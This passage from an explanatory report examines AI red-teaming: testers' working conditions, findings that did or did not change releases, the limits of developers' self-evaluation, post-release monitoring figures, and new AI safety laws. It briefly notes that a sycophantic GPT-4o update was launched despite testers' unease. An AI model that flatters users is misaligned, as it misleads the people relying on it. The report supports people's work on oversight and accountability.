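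Red teamers often had little standing to object. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at disturbing material. One tester said managers had gradually moved women into testing for AI-generated pornography, partly because they thought women were less likely to quit.

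One company responded well when people testing its therapy chatbot showed signs of distress. Staff spoke to them in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

The study is good evidence that these pressures exist, but it can't show how common they are. More than half the participants had been red-teaming for less than a year, and their average age was 26. The researchers found them through social networks and then asked early participants to suggest others, who may have had similar experiences. Only two were women, so the account of how managers divided the work between men and women is based on very few people. Keyword lists may also be more common in China than elsewhere, because the government closely regulates online content there. The researchers relied solely on the participants' accounts of what their managers did.

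Large Western developers may treat their red teams better, but those teams work under some of the same conditions. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and that confidentiality agreements may keep them from raising concerns publicly. Microsoft says it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

### Findings that changed a release and findings that did not

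OpenAI's fixes to DALL-E and to GPT-4o's voice imitation are the clearest examples of red-teaming that changed a product before release. In both cases, the engineers could deal with the problem without abandoning the product.

By contrast, managers launched the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite testers' unease. A concern is easy to overrule when it isn't quantified and all the quantitative results support launching. Findings also have to reach someone with the authority to act on them, and the early signs of the Hugging Face incident never reached such a person.

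Outside pressure can make organisations more likely to act on a finding. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only after the US government had imposed export controls. One red teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues worked on a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up. Its early test results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the team under a lot of pressure. The product director couldn't just declare the results good enough, because Apple controlled access to the store.

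Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026, a broader step than any single repair. In explaining the pause, the company did not say whether a particular red-team result had prompted it.

These cases don't show how often findings change releases, because developers are happy to describe faults they fixed in time, while cases where they ignored a warning tend to come out through anonymous interviews or after something has gone wrong. A developer could give a fairer picture by publishing, for each release, how many serious findings its red team made, how many the engineers fixed, and how many the managers knowingly accepted. It could do this without revealing how the attacks worked.

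### Whether developers can judge their own systems

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that a developer's own evaluations can't ensure safety, however competent the staff. They say a company that wants to launch will design its tests to confirm that the product is ready, and competition will shorten the time for finding faults. They also say internal red teams are mostly adult technical professionals, who may not notice how a prompt would affect a child or a confused older person. Both researchers belonged to OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers.

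The incentive problem would remain even if testing were done with perfect honesty. Suppose a month's delay would cost a company $10 million and remove a 5% chance of an accident causing $1 billion in damage. The delay would prevent $50 million of expected damage, so the public would be better off. But if the company had to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it would expect to save only $5 million by delaying, so launching on time would be more profitable.

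There is some evidence that commercial pressure affects decisions. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 45% of respondents, including 56% of technical leaders, said that prioritising speed over governance was a main obstacle to governing AI well.

But companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Gillespie and colleagues note that business customers want chatbots that don't make things up, and that the first company to make its products reliable could capture the market. This incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice and can blame on the product. It is much weaker when a chatbot slowly makes a lonely person lonelier, because the harm takes months to appear and has many possible causes. Williams and Scurrell expect developers to put off work on this kind of harm.

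Self-evaluation can be candid, and developers sometimes publish results that don't suit them. OpenAI's researchers disclosed the weaknesses of their own forecasts, and Microsoft employees criticised attack success rates. But outsiders can't tell which unfavourable results a company has withheld.

Williams and Scurrell support their case for outside evaluation by pointing to aviation, medicines and financial auditing, which all require some form of independent oversight. The comparison makes the idea plausible, but nobody has yet measured how much more outside evaluators would find in AI systems, and Williams and Scurrell list that measurement as future work. They also accept that commercial interests can capture outside evaluators, and that audits can become a ritual that produces documents without making anything safer.

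Defenders of internal evaluation can reply that outsiders lack the most useful evidence. A developer knows what its users ask, how often its system fails and, in many cases, how the model reasoned before it answered. OpenAI's forecasts were less accurate when its researchers had only public conversations to use. Companies give some outsiders access to their models. Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in AI risk and red-teaming over the past year, and has testing agreements with US and UK government institutes. But being able to attack a model doesn't show outsiders how millions of people use it.

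The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. Only the developer can easily supply the conversations, but an outside auditor could choose the sample, write the scoring instructions and set the threshold while the data stayed on the company's computers. As OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, the developer could also register its forecasts publicly before a release, so that a bad prediction would be harder to forget. Neither step would remove the temptation to launch too early, but both would make it easier for others to notice a premature launch.

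### Two figures on monitoring after release

Williams and Scurrell also argue that companies do too little to monitor their systems after release. They cite two figures, but the original sources support a weaker conclusion.

Williams and Scurrell report that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after release. They cite *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, in which Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) took the figure from an earlier review. That review examined public FDA documents on 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023 and found that 62 of the documents, or 9.0%, contained a prospective study for monitoring the device on the market.

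The 9% measures what the approval documents contained. A company may monitor its device without saying so in those documents, and a prospective study is more specific than a plan, so the share of companies that monitor their devices could be much higher. The figure also has little to do with chatbots, since more than three-quarters of the devices were for radiology and Dolin and colleagues explicitly exclude language models from their argument.

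In the Gradient Flow survey, 48% of organisations reported monitoring the AI systems they have in use. But only 30% had put a generative AI system into use at all, so some of those that reported no monitoring may have had nothing to monitor. The figure for small firms is also unreliable, because the published results give it as 9% in one place and 29% in another.

The organisers recruited the survey's 351 respondents through newsletters, industry partners and online advertising, rather than sampling companies at random. Pacific AI, the survey's sponsor, also helped to recruit people through its newsletter. The results are consistent with widespread neglect of monitoring, but they don't establish how widespread it is. They also provide little evidence about the few companies that build the most capable models, since respondents came from many industries and a third worked for organisations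 with 500 or fewer employees.

### What the rules require

Until recently, developers could decide for themselves whether to act on red-team findings. Several laws now impose duties on the largest developers, though some laws require more than others.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. But the law doesn't prescribe particular tests or require an outside audit.

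Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law mostly deals with catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that often responded badly to suicidal users would probably not trigger a report. Williams and Scurrell think that high reporting thresholds, in this law and in Europe's, are one reason public counts of AI incidents are far too low.

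New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is similar to California's law but will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which no earlier state law required.

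The European Union's AI Act addresses testing more directly. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, must evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing that they document. They must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A single death, or serious harm to one person's health, can count as a serious incident, which is a much lower threshold than California's.

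The Act doesn't make these developers publish their red-teaming results or hire an auditor, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the United States, federal commitments remain voluntary. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The White House said in December that they would do both by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what they should check.

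None of these duties requires a developer to predict how often its system will cause a given harm and then compare the prediction with what happened. The closest requirement is in a separate part of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of these systems must collect data on how they perform throughout their lifetime and use it to check that they still comply with the law. A system could pass that check even if its failure rate were ten times what the developer had expected.

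An auditor could ask for the comparison without a new law. This would require the developer's pre-release forecasts, a sample of later use drawn by the auditor, and a list of the serious findings that managers chose to accept.
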